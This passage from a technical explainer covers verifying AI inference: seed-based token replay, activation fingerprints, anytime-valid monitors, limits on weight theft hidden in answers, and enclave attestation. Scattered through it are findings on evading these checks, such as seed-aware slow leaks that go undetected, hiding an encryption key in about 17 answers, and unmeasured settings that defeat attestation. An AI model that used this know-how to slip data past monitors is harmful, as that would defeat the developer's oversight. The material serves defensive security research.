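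The temperature change became detectable on all three models when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, although detection took a few thousand tokens. Matching hardware also made large errors from honest servers much rarer on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Among tokens that passed the sampler's filters, about one in 1,000 scored above 4.0 when an H200 checked an A100. When an H200 checked another H200, only about one in 100,000 scored above 2.4. The two smaller models had little noise on any hardware, so matching made less difference to them.

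Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a faulty sampler that chose 1% of tokens at random from the model's top candidates, ignoring their probabilities. When it chose between the top two, the average score failed to detect the fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware. A version that used only the most extreme scores separated faulty from honest batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens. About 100 of those tokens would have come from the fault, and roughly half of those 100 would have been the model's top candidate anyway.

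### Comparing the model's internal values

Tokens are a coarse signal, because two runs can differ internally and still choose the same word. Activation fingerprints capture those differences. For each token, a model produces activations, which are lists of at least 4,096 numbers in modern language models. Storing them all would take too much space, so Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Activation-DiFR, compresses them with a random matrix P:

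f = P · a

Here a is the list of activations and f is a much shorter list, of perhaps eight or 32 numbers. The server saves f when it generates the answer. The verifier calculates its own f with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random compression of this kind roughly preserves distances, so a large difference in the activations should remain large in the fingerprints.

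Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from only two tokens, with an AUC above 0.999, or 0.985 when restricted to false-positive rates below 1%. It detected the 8-bit cache almost perfectly with 16 tokens, whereas Token-DiFR needed thousands.

TOPLOC, an earlier method by Ong and colleagues, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. To detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 on Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR used 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC used 0.63. When an H200 checked Qwen3-30B-A3B running on an A100, they used 7.25 and 32 bytes per token, respectively. At these rates, Activation-DiFR would produce between 1.6 and 36 gigabytes a day for a service that generates 10 million 500-token responses daily, so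 storage is not a serious obstacle.

Fingerprints do not verify sampling, which is a serious limitation. They confirm that the approved model processed a text, but not that it generated the words. If someone changed the output from "The cat slept" to "The cat sang", running the model on the altered text would still produce valid activations, and a fingerprint made from them would pass. At false-positive rates below 1%, Activation-DiFR was barely better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or a changed temperature, however many tokens it used.

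A saboteur could exploit this gap, but a provider trying to save money would gain nothing from it, because it would still have to run the real model to get valid fingerprints. The fingerprints also come from the inference server, the machine under suspicion, whereas a separate API server can log the tokens. Fingerprints help a developer find faulty or lower-precision servers quickly, but for these reasons they cannot replace checking the tokens against the seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods for critical applications.

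### Tests that do not need the seed

If the seed is unavailable, the verifier can still measure how likely the model was to write the logged text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. In the example with three candidates, A scores 0.57, B 1.07 and C 2.37. The correct token, B, looks more suspicious than A because the verifier doesn't know that the seed favoured B.

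Cross-entropy needed roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantisation. It did better at detecting the small temperature change on mixed hardware, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the text. But Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider could disguise a quantised model with a simple adjustment that reduced detection by cross-entropy to near chance, although Token-DiFR still detected the model.

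Other tests compare whole sets of answers. Gao and colleagues collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy, then measure how much the two sets differ using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. This doesn't require access to the service's logits. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks the service's answer among them. If both sets of answers come from the same model, every rank should be equally common. They reported that the test could not reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original, a difference that Token-DiFR detects within a few thousand tokens.

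An outsider can also run Token-DiFR at temperature zero, where there is no sampling noise to reproduce. Karvonen and colleagues note that this needs no cooperation from the provider if the weights are public. However, a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

A developer with its own logs and seeds has better options than outside tests for routine checks. But outside tests don't rely on the log, so staff with test accounts could use them to look for large changes that never reach the verifier.

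### Limiting false alarms over months of checks

Using one threshold for every kind of text makes the false-alarm rate uneven. A poem has many places where several words would fit, and therefore more near ties than a list of consecutive numbers, so untampered poems would set off more false alarms. *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, a companion paper that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues wrote for a December 2026 workshop, groups tokens by how uncertain the model was and evens out the false-alarm rate across the groups. It also adds a test for whole responses.

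Conformal methods set thresholds by ranking scores from honest runs, without assuming that the noise follows a particular distribution. In the standard version, with 999 such scores and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score in ascending order. If the score from a new honest run comes from the same source as these, it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold.

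The guarantee for the companion paper's response test covers a single look at the data. A monitor that runs every day has many chances to raise a false alarm, and even a rare one becomes likely eventually. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* deals with this by keeping a running measure of evidence, known as an e-process, which starts at 1. The researchers choose a suspicious event, such as a mismatched token where the verifier's top two totals were far apart. They use honest responses to estimate an upper limit q on how often the event occurs normally. After each new response, the monitor multiplies its evidence by

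1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The monitor sets λ from earlier responses, and a larger λ makes the evidence move faster.

For example, if q is 5% and λ is 4, each response with the event multiplies the evidence by 4.8, and each response without it multiplies it by 0.8. For honest traffic at the 5% limit, the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. If the event occurs in four of eight responses, the evidence reaches 4.8⁴ × 0.8⁴, or about 217.

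The monitor raises an alarm at 200. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that honest traffic reaches that level to one in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for calibration errors raises the overall limit to 1%. In practice, the monitor averages seven such measures, each with a different minimum gap between the top two totals, so it can respond to both frequent small deviations and rare large ones.

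Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 honest responses per model, and it raised no false alarms. They compared it with a rule that raises an alarm at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' classifier labels dangerous. That rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of the honest streams. The comparison is somewhat harsh on Rinberg and colleagues, who left the developer to decide how to combine the labels.

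The 1% limit holds only while the prompts, model and serving setup resemble those used for calibration. If a company starts serving programmers instead of novelists, or changes its accelerators, it may have to recalibrate. The limit also applies to each monitor separately, so a developer with one monitor on each of 1,000 servers could expect up to ten false alarms over the life of the system.

### What a replay costs

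The verifier reads a logged response in a single pass, called prefill. This is faster than generating the response, because generation requires the model to reload its cache from memory for every token. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill's throughput at three to five times that of generation, and Rinberg and colleagues put it at three to ten times.

This does not mean that a replay costs between a tenth and a third as much as the original request. The verifier has to process the prompt as well as the answer, and the server had already processed the prompt by prefill. If the prompt has P tokens, the answer has O tokens, and prefill is s times faster than writing, then:

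cost of replay ÷ cost of original = (P + O) ÷ (P + s · O)

The table applies this formula to a few cases. In the last row, the server reused results it had saved from an earlier turn of the conversation instead of processing the prompt again, so the original computation does not include P.

| Prompt and answer | Prefill 3 times faster | Prefill 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,000 tokens | 35% | 11% |
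| 500 and 500 tokens | 50% | 18% |
| 5,000 and 500 tokens | 85% | 55% |
| 5,000 (saved) and 500 tokens | 367% | 110% |

In a test workload that Xin and colleagues built from real chats, about 64% of the prompt tokens repeated the previous turn, so a server can often save work by reusing its saved results. The verifier should not use those results, because an intruder might have altered them. It can save its own results for the system prompt, which many requests share, but a random sample will rarely include two turns of the same conversation. Long conversations therefore take more computation to check, because the verifier usually has to reprocess the earlier turns.

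Replaying 1% of responses adds 3.7% to the computation in the worst of these cases and less than 1.2% in the others. Running the whole service deterministically could easily add more, since Detent increased the time per token by 4% to 17%. Whether deterministic running is worth this overhead depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect.

### What the results imply for malicious edits

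Most of the changes that Karvonen and colleagues tested resemble mistakes or cost-cutting. These changes slightly affect the whole output, so evidence builds up over thousands of tokens.

Averaging scores can make a few altered tokens undetectable, as rough arithmetic with their figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B shows. When an H200 checked honest A100 output, the average score was 0.02 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If scores are independent, the average for an honest 500-token response typically varies by about 0.011. One altered token with a score of 2.5 raises the average by 0.005, too little to distinguish from that variation. Twenty such tokens raise it by 0.1, which is easy to detect. But if the verifier averages over 5,000 tokens from ten responses, the same twenty tokens raise the average by only 0.01, less than the difference between honest A100 and H200 runs. A developer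 worried about targeted edits should therefore score each response separately and also look at its most extreme tokens. Exact replay would work better still, because a single unexplained token would justify an investigation.

The weight-theft experiments give some evidence about deliberate manipulation of the sampler. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor detected every simulated attacker who could not use the seed, typically within six to 14 responses. Attackers who knew the seed and made only small deviations often went undetected for all 250 responses, especially on the mixture-of-experts models. Keeping the seed away from the inference server would presumably help, but the server's sampler normally needs it.

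Karvonen and colleagues' best evidence on altered prompts was accidental. They sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B and compared the answers with their own copy of the model. Groq scored close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow scored close to an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three scored higher, and two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template with an older system prompt, which the researchers think probably explains much of the difference. The companies had no apparent malicious purpose, but the result suggests that Token-DiFR can detect a changed system prompt when the verifier supplies its own. It doesn't show how small a change to the prompt the method could detect, because other differences between the services may have contributed.

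Karvonen and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models. A fine-tune that changes the model's style everywhere would probably be detectable after enough tokens, as quantisation is. Detection is harder to predict for a small adapter that acts only on a trigger. When the trigger appears, the altered answer may differ greatly from the approved model's, and the scores should be high if the verifier samples that response. On all other requests, the adapter might change the logits by less than ordinary rounding does, so the verifier would have no sign of it. A developer could measure this before relying on the check by training harmless adapters of this kind, loading them on a test server and counting how many responses the verifier needs to detect each one.

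## Limiting weight theft through a compromised server

Someone who controls the inference server can steal the model by hiding small pieces of its weights in answers that read normally. An accomplice with an ordinary user account can then collect the pieces and reassemble the weights. Verifiable inference can detect this because the server has to alter its answers to hide the pieces.

Model weights are large, so a company can make them slow to steal by capping the amount of data that leaves its data centre, as Anthropic does according to Rinberg and colleagues. But it can't tightly cap the model's answers without restricting the service.

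Rinberg and colleagues therefore limit how much hidden information the answers can hold, to make theft too slow to be useful. If 10,000 compromised servers each sent out a ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft could be over before anyone responded. A leak that lasts days or weeks gives the security team time to stop it. At 1% of the weights a month, the theft would take more than eight years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

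### The thieves and the warden

The researchers define the problem as a game. One thief, the sender, controls the inference server. The other, the receiver, is outside the company. A guard called the warden inspects what passes between them. The game has five steps:

1. The sender and receiver agree on any plan they like.
2. The sender gets a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and a random seed.
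3. The sender writes an answer.
4. The warden checks the answer against the seed. If the warden flags it, the thieves lose.
5. Otherwise, the receiver reads the answer and tries to write down the whole string.

A random n-bit string can't be compressed, and the receiver has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of guessing it. A good warden keeps the thieves' chance of winning very close to that figure. It must also rarely flag honest answers, because flagging every answer would prevent theft but make the service unusable.

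The central bound comes from counting the different answers that the warden accepts for a given prompt and seed. If it accepts only eight, the receiver can get at most eight different messages, which is enough to convey three bits. A 10-bit string has 1,024 possible values, so the thieves can win at most eight times in 1,024, whatever plan they chose. In general, N accepted answers can carry at most log₂ N bits. The main attraction of this approach is that the developer doesn't have to guess how the thieves hide their data.

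The same reasoning works for each token. If the warden would accept kₜ tokens at position t, the whole answer can carry at most

Σₜ log₂ kₜ

bits. A position with one acceptable token adds nothing, and a position with two adds one bit. Consider a 500-token answer in which 480 positions have one acceptable token and 20 have two. It can carry at most 20 bits. Without any check, a server with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens could send 17.2 bits per token, or about 8,600 bits in the same answer.

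Numerical noise determines how many positions have more than one acceptable token. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points in this map led to only one next token. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware, the figure was 99.8%.

Loosening the check to reduce false alarms lets more tokens pass, which gives thieves more room to hide weight data in the output. Exactly repeatable inference would remove that room by leaving only one acceptable answer. As an easier improvement, the researchers suggest that the server settle near ties between tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

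### What the three theorems assume

Rinberg and colleagues prove three versions of the bound. The most general one holds even if both thieves know the seed and the model's exact probabilities. It relies on the trusted verifier, log and random selection described earlier, and it assumes the weights can leave the server only through the model's answers. The researchers think a skilled thief could get close to this bound in practice.

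An outsider receiving stolen weights may know the probabilities of the model whose answers carry them, even before the theft is complete. The thieves may have already stolen a smaller model and be using its answers to smuggle out a larger one. The receiver could also have trained a close imitation of the large model for one narrow kind of prompt.

The other two theorems give tighter limits but assume that the receiver doesn't know the seed. They also require each new random number to depend on the tokens already written. Otherwise, a server could compute all its random numbers in advance and search for an answer with unusually many near ties.

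In one approach, a trusted machine releases the next random number only after the server has committed to a token, so the two machines must communicate for every token. The seed must also be longer than the answer, so that the answer is too short to reveal it.

The remaining theorem avoids that exchange by assuming the server has time to try only a limited number of alternatives. A developer could enforce this by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed. The developer must also keep the key that generates the random numbers secret from the thieves. If a share p of positions have q acceptable tokens each and the rest have only one, the answer can carry only slightly more than p × log₂ q bits per token. With p = 4% and q = 2, that is about 0.04 bits per token, or 20 bits in 500 tokens.

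The researchers say the extra cryptography takes little time compared with running the model, although it requires careful engineering.

### How much four models could leak

The experiments measured how many tokens the check would accept, which gives an upper limit on how much any thief could steal. The researchers didn't attempt a theft. They sent 500 prompts from a collection of real chats to four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, and generated up to 500 tokens per answer.

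Each token gets one of three labels, based on how plausible it was under the seed. A token with a good score is safe. A token with a poor score is suspicious if it is among the model's top few candidates and dangerous otherwise. In the main results, the cutoff is the top eight, so a suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

With verification, thieves using a compromised server to steal the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B could extract less than about 0.086 bits per token. This is less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, which slows them down by a factor of more than 200. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the verification only slightly.

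The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The second figure fits the results, which plot the percentage of legitimate tokens that the check wrongly labels dangerous. The rate is therefore about one token in 10,000. At 1%, more than 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one token labelled dangerous.

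For the limit to hold, the developer also has to watch for an excess of suspicious tokens. Honest servers produce few of them, under 0.5% of all tokens in the main results, but a dishonest server could produce many more and exceed the limit without producing any dangerous tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues used ordinary prompts, and an early version of their paper left open how much a thief could gain by choosing better ones. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on ordinary prompts across six models, with the lowest for the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Rinberg and colleagues give a higher figure for that model, possibly because they report the best results from many combinations of settings. In Kezins's tests, the slowdown fell to between 60 and 118 times when the attacker chose the prompts. Kezins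 recommends adjusting the threshold to the model's uncertainty at each token.

### Stealing a 1 TB model

Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 GB and the service sends out 1,000 GB of text a day. If every byte of that text could carry a byte of the weights, stealing them would take about one day. If only 0.5% of the traffic could carry weights, a thief would get 5 GB a day and need 200 days. At the lowest slowdown Kezins found, the theft would take 60 days.

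Real text can't carry as much information as its size in bytes suggests, even without a check. A token is roughly four characters long and takes up four bytes, but choosing one of 150,000 tokens conveys only 17.2 bits, or just over two bytes. On that basis, the unprotected theft would take almost two days and the protected one just over a year.

Answers that carried 17.2 bits per token would also be gibberish, which anyone could spot. If a careful thief could instead hide one bit per token in fluent text, the theft would take 32 days without the check and about a year with it, a slowdown of about 12 times rather than 200. The 200-fold slowdown is relative to theft at the theoretical maximum rate, and the improvement over a simpler filter for strange text would be smaller.

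The example also assumes that the thieves receive every answer the service sends. An answer normally goes only to the user who asked for it, so the thieves would need enough accounts to generate all the traffic themselves. If their accounts received 1% of the traffic, the theft would take 55 years instead of 200 days. Smaller services also leak more slowly. At the limit of 0.086 bits per token, a service that sends 10 million 500-token answers a day would leak about 54 MB a day, and leaking 1 TB would take about 50 years even if the thieves received every answer.

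Thieves could ignore the limit and hope that the verifier doesn't pick their answers, but they need so many answers that this is unlikely to work. At the maximum rate, a 500-token answer carries about 1 KB. If the developer checks 1% of answers at random, the verifier will pick one of the thieves' answers after 100 on average. By then they have about 100 KB, or a ten-millionth of the model. Random checks therefore work much better against weight theft than against a saboteur who needs to alter only one answer.

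### Combining evidence from many answers

An attacker who steals the weights slowly can avoid producing any single token that looks dangerous. A fixed threshold applies to each token separately, so it misses a weak pattern that continues for weeks.

The monitor that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues published in October 2026 instead combines evidence from successive answers while keeping false alarms within the 1% limit described earlier. The limit holds however long the monitor runs and however often the developer checks the evidence, which is what "anytime-valid" means in the paper's title.

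For each model, the researchers used 125 honest answers to choose seven thresholds for the gap between the verifier's top two tokens. They used another 125 to estimate how often honest answers contain a mismatch beyond each threshold. On the honest test answers, taken in their original order, the evidence never rose above about 1.2, below the alarm level of 200.

The monitor caught all the simulated thieves who lacked the seed. They leaked an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. A rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token caught none of them, because their deviations were at most suspicious under the labels from Rinberg and colleagues. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, these thieves leaked about 0.7% of the maximum, more than the 0.5% limit, so the developer can't ignore suspicious tokens.

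Thieves who knew the seed were much harder to catch. The table gives their leak rate in bits per token, followed by the share of simulated attacks the monitor detected within 250 answers.

| Model | Slowest leak | Medium leak | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
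| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The last two are the noisier mixture-of-experts models, which make it easier for a thief to hide stolen data. At 0.030 bits per token, stealing 1 TB from the service with 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take almost three years. But that rate was only the fastest the researchers tried on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a thief might be able to leak data faster without being detected.

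Watching for longer adds evidence only if mismatches occur more often than the monitor's upper estimate for honest traffic, and an estimate based on 125 honest answers has to be cautious. Even if none of the 125 contained a certain kind of mismatch, the method would allow for it in up to 5.6% of honest answers. With 10,000 honest answers and no such mismatch, that limit would fall to 0.07%. A large developer could easily collect that many, so its monitor might be considerably more sensitive than the one in the experiment.

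Those answers have to come from a period when the developer knows the server is clean. If an intruder is already leaking data during calibration, the monitor will treat the leak as normal. The researchers ran one request at a time, whereas a busy server handles many together and probably produces more numerical noise. They built their 1,000 simulated streams for each test by resampling the same 250 answers, so the percentages don't show how much results would vary between deployments.

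A developer can also make the receiver's job harder by withholding the model's scores for its top candidate tokens. The simulated thieves relied on the service to return these scores along with the answer. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface has no field for them and that Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. The attacks in the experiment would fail without the scores, though a thief could still use a slower method that needs only the text.

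### Other ways to steal the weights

The bound covers only information leaked through the text of the replies. A compromised server could also leak information through their timing, which the verifier doesn't check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths. Their analysis also excludes physical theft of a server or disk.

Verifiable inference doesn't stop an employee with permission to download the weights, because stealing them doesn't require altering any answers. Limited access and short-lived credentials have to protect against this kind of theft. Verifiable inference also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a large number of legitimate answers.

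The protection depends on the weights being large, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks could still reveal small secrets. At 0.030 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such a leak went undetected for 250 answers. If the thieves had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights, that key could be enough to decrypt it. The developer should therefore keep the keys for its backups off the inference server.

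The verification server also needs protection because it holds its own copy of the weights. It needs to send little more than the result of each check, so the developer can block almost all other outgoing traffic.

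## Confidential computing and hardware attestation

A replay check catches an altered answer only if the answer is in the sample. Confidential computing protects every answer by making the inference server harder to alter. The server runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the software that the enclave has loaded. Anyone who trusts the processor's maker can use the report to learn what is running, without trusting the people who run the server.

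*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to build such a service. The design assumes that an attacker, possibly an insider, controls every machine and network outside the enclave.

### From measurement to signed answer

As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. If cᵢ is the next component, such as the operating system or the serving program, the register changes from Rᵢ₋₁ to

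Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

Software can add to the register but can't undo an earlier step. A malicious program that loads early therefore leaves its hash in the record, and the final value, called the measurement, is wrong.

The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that each chip contains a unique secret key, which certifies the key that signs the report. A chain of certificates links both keys to the chip maker. Without this chain, a verifier would know only that some key had signed the report. The verifier also supplies a random number to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

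Outside the enclave, the weights are encrypted. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the enclave gets the decryption key from a key server:

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, keeps the private one and puts the public one in its attestation report.
2. The enclave sends the report to the key server.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the ones it has been set to accept.
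4. If the report passes, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.

An administrator who intercepts the key server's reply can't read it, because the private key never leaves the enclave.

The enclave can sign its answers in much the same way. It creates a key pair for signatures, includes the public key in its report, and signs each answer together with a hash of the request. To forge a signature, an intruder would have to take over the approved program inside the enclave, not just the server around it.

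Accelerators complicate confidential computing because they are separate devices with their own memory. Recent Nvidia accelerators support it directly by signing their own attestation reports and encrypting the data they exchange with the processor. A developer with older accelerators can attach them to the processor's enclave instead, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight", partly because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

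### What an administrator can no longer do

An administrator normally has complete control of a server. With confidential computing, the administrator can't read the weights from the processor's memory, because the hardware encrypts that memory and disables the usual debugging features. If they change the serving code, its measurement changes too, and the key server doesn't release the decryption key.

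Loading a different model is harder to prevent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose enclave program that can load many models, so a measurement of the program alone doesn't identify the weights. The program loads the weights after startup, when the measurement is complete. The developer therefore has to include the hash of the approved weights in the measured settings, as Modelwrap does. Tinfoil notes that a company can do this without publishing its weights. The company's customers can confirm they are getting the same model each time, even though they can't inspect it.

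The administrator can still run an ordinary server alongside the approved one, or start a second enclave with another model. Gloria Z points out that an attestation report covers only one enclave. The API server should therefore reject any answer that lacks a valid signature from an approved enclave. If the insider also controls the API server, the user's software has to check the signature.

Confidential computing doesn't stop an administrator from switching the server off. The administrator can also see when requests arrive and how much data they contain, which may reveal something about the users.

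Engineers also lose some useful tools. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential mode disables detailed profiling of the accelerator and makes its usual timing functions unreliable. Nvidia restricts these functions because they could leak protected data. But staff need such tools to find out why a service is slow, so they may press for exceptions. An exception that lets the enclave run in debugging mode would undo much of the protection.

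### Bugs, settings and prompts

Attestation establishes which program is running, but the program may have bugs. For example, a flaw in the code that reads incoming requests could let an attacker run their own code inside the enclave, where the weights are decrypted. The measurement would not change, because the machine took it at startup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend removing all unnecessary software from the enclave. Gloria Z describes designs that leave out even the shell, the program administrators use to type commands.

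The measurement may also omit something that affects the answers, such as a feature flag, an environment variable or a startup option. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security company Trail of Bits, which identified incomplete measurements as a major source of vulnerabilities. Gloria Z thinks such gaps are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since an attacker who finds one doesn't need to break any cryptography.

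The system prompt can easily fall outside what attestation covers. If another server adds the prompt and sends it to the enclave with the user's message, the enclave treats both as ordinary input. If Grok had run this way in May 2025, the enclave would have processed the unauthorised instruction and put a valid signature on every answer about "white genocide".

To prevent this, the developer can put the approved prompt in the measured settings and have the enclave add it to each request. Every change to the prompt would then produce a new measurement, which the key server would have to accept before the enclave could load the weights. For more flexibility, the enclave could instead accept any prompt that carries the required signatures, and the measurement would cover the signature rule rather than the prompt's text. The enclave would also have to check the prompt's version number, or an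 insider could bring back a prompt that the company had withdrawn.

### Insiders who approve measurements

Someone has to set the key server's policy on which measurements to accept. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit this policy can, in effect, decrypt the weights. The same person could also approve an altered serving program, which would pass every attestation check.

The risk depends partly on where the key server runs. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option, but an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could change the policy, and the provider itself might be able to bypass it. The developer can instead run a key server on its own machine. This removes the risk from the cloud account, but the developer has to build the server securely and make sure it checks attestation reports correctly. The developer would presumably still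 need to monitor its own administrators.

A third option is to run the key server inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this. Building such a server is difficult because some enclaves have no permanent storage for the key.

The developer can log every use of the key server to help trace misuse. For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when an inference server needs to load the weights. An insider would then have few opportunities to request the key, although a crashed inference server might take longer to restart.

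The developer must also remove old measurements from the policy. If the company fixes a serious bug in the program, the key server will still release the weights to the flawed version until someone revokes its approval. Similarly, Gloria Z says a verifier should stop accepting old versions of the chip's firmware as soon as the maker fixes a vulnerability.

An honest approver can also approve a malicious program by mistake. Reviewers read source code, but the hash is computed from the finished program that a build machine produces from that source. An insider who controls the build machine can therefore insert malicious code after the review. To protect against this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical program. A second team can then repeat the build, as it would repeat a quantisation, before anyone approves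 the measurement.

Confidential computing and attestation do not protect copies of the weights outside the enclave. Training normally leaves an unencrypted copy, and an insider who can reach it does not need to attack the inference server. The developer can destroy that copy after encrypting the weights, or train the model inside an enclave.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. Its main purpose is to keep users' data secret, even from Apple's staff. That secrecy depends on the integrity of the software, because altered software could copy the data elsewhere.

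Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a user's device checks a server's software before sending it a request. Apple publishes the measurements of all production software in an append-only log. The device obtains attestations from a group of servers and encrypts its request only for those running software in the log. If an Apple employee secretly installed unlogged software on one server, users' devices would refuse to send it requests.

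Apple also publishes the software itself, so researchers can compare it with the measurements. They can download each release, run it on a Mac and check the log's consistency, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

An insider who got a malicious release through Apple's approval process would still have to put its measurement in the public log. Outsiders might not recognise the problem at once, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, and until then researchers may have only a hash. Publication makes such an attack much riskier for the insider but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

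Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers have no remote shell, and staff can't add one while a server is running. Apple also removed general-purpose logging and allows only a fixed set of reviewed logs and metrics to leave each server. These restrictions limit what an administrator can do, even during an outage.

Private Cloud Compute also makes it hard to attack a particular person. The system that assigns requests to servers doesn't know who sent them, and a relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, so an attacker who controlled one server would receive a small, roughly random share of requests. This helps against rare, targeted tampering, which sampled replay checks are poor at catching. Developers that serve large companies may find this design harder to copy, because they usually have to know which customer to bill and which settings to apply.

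In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia accelerators. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps an append-only record of every machine that Google contributes. Components that an attacker could use to steal user data must also pass attestation checks from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

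Outsiders can't verify everything about the system from its software. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of how it prepares servers for use, and it publishes the auditor's reports.

### The effect on speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same models with confidential mode on and off on servers with up to eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard settings. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested Nvidia's newer B300 and generally found larger losses.

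| Test | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One B200, standard SGLang software | 34–39% |
| One B200, modified SGLang software, most tests | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-weight model | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, same model, 256-token answers | 14% |
| One B300, service with a limited request rate | 1% |
| One B300, models without experts | 13–14% |
| One B300, mixture-of-experts models | 25–28% |

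The accelerator's arithmetic is almost as fast with confidential computing as without it. Most of the delay comes from communication between the processor and the accelerator. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the processor sent took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A model with nine billion weights needed about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, so a step that would otherwise take 4.5 milliseconds took about 2.3 milliseconds longer. Software can avoid nearly all of this delay by recording the instructions in advance and sending them as one package. In a simplified test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

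Yin and Wang traced the slowdown in their tests to a similar bottleneck. Serving software tries to copy several pieces of data at once to save time, but in confidential mode the copies run one at a time. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that earlier work on Nvidia's Hopper generation also identified data transfer as an important cause of the slowdown.

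The loss may grow as accelerators improve, because calculations speed up while transfers don't. With the same software and workload, the loss was about 10% on Nvidia's slower RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the B300. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time and ran most tests only once, so the smaller differences they measured are less reliable. Both papers come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Both attribute most of the loss to software that companies can change.

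Loading a model can also take much longer in confidential mode. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-weight model with the default software, but only 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode. A developer that has to replace a compromised server quickly would want the faster loader ready beforehand.

### Models that fill many accelerators

*AViD Workshop 2026* reported in May that confidential computing was typically not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Such a model may need more memory than one server has.

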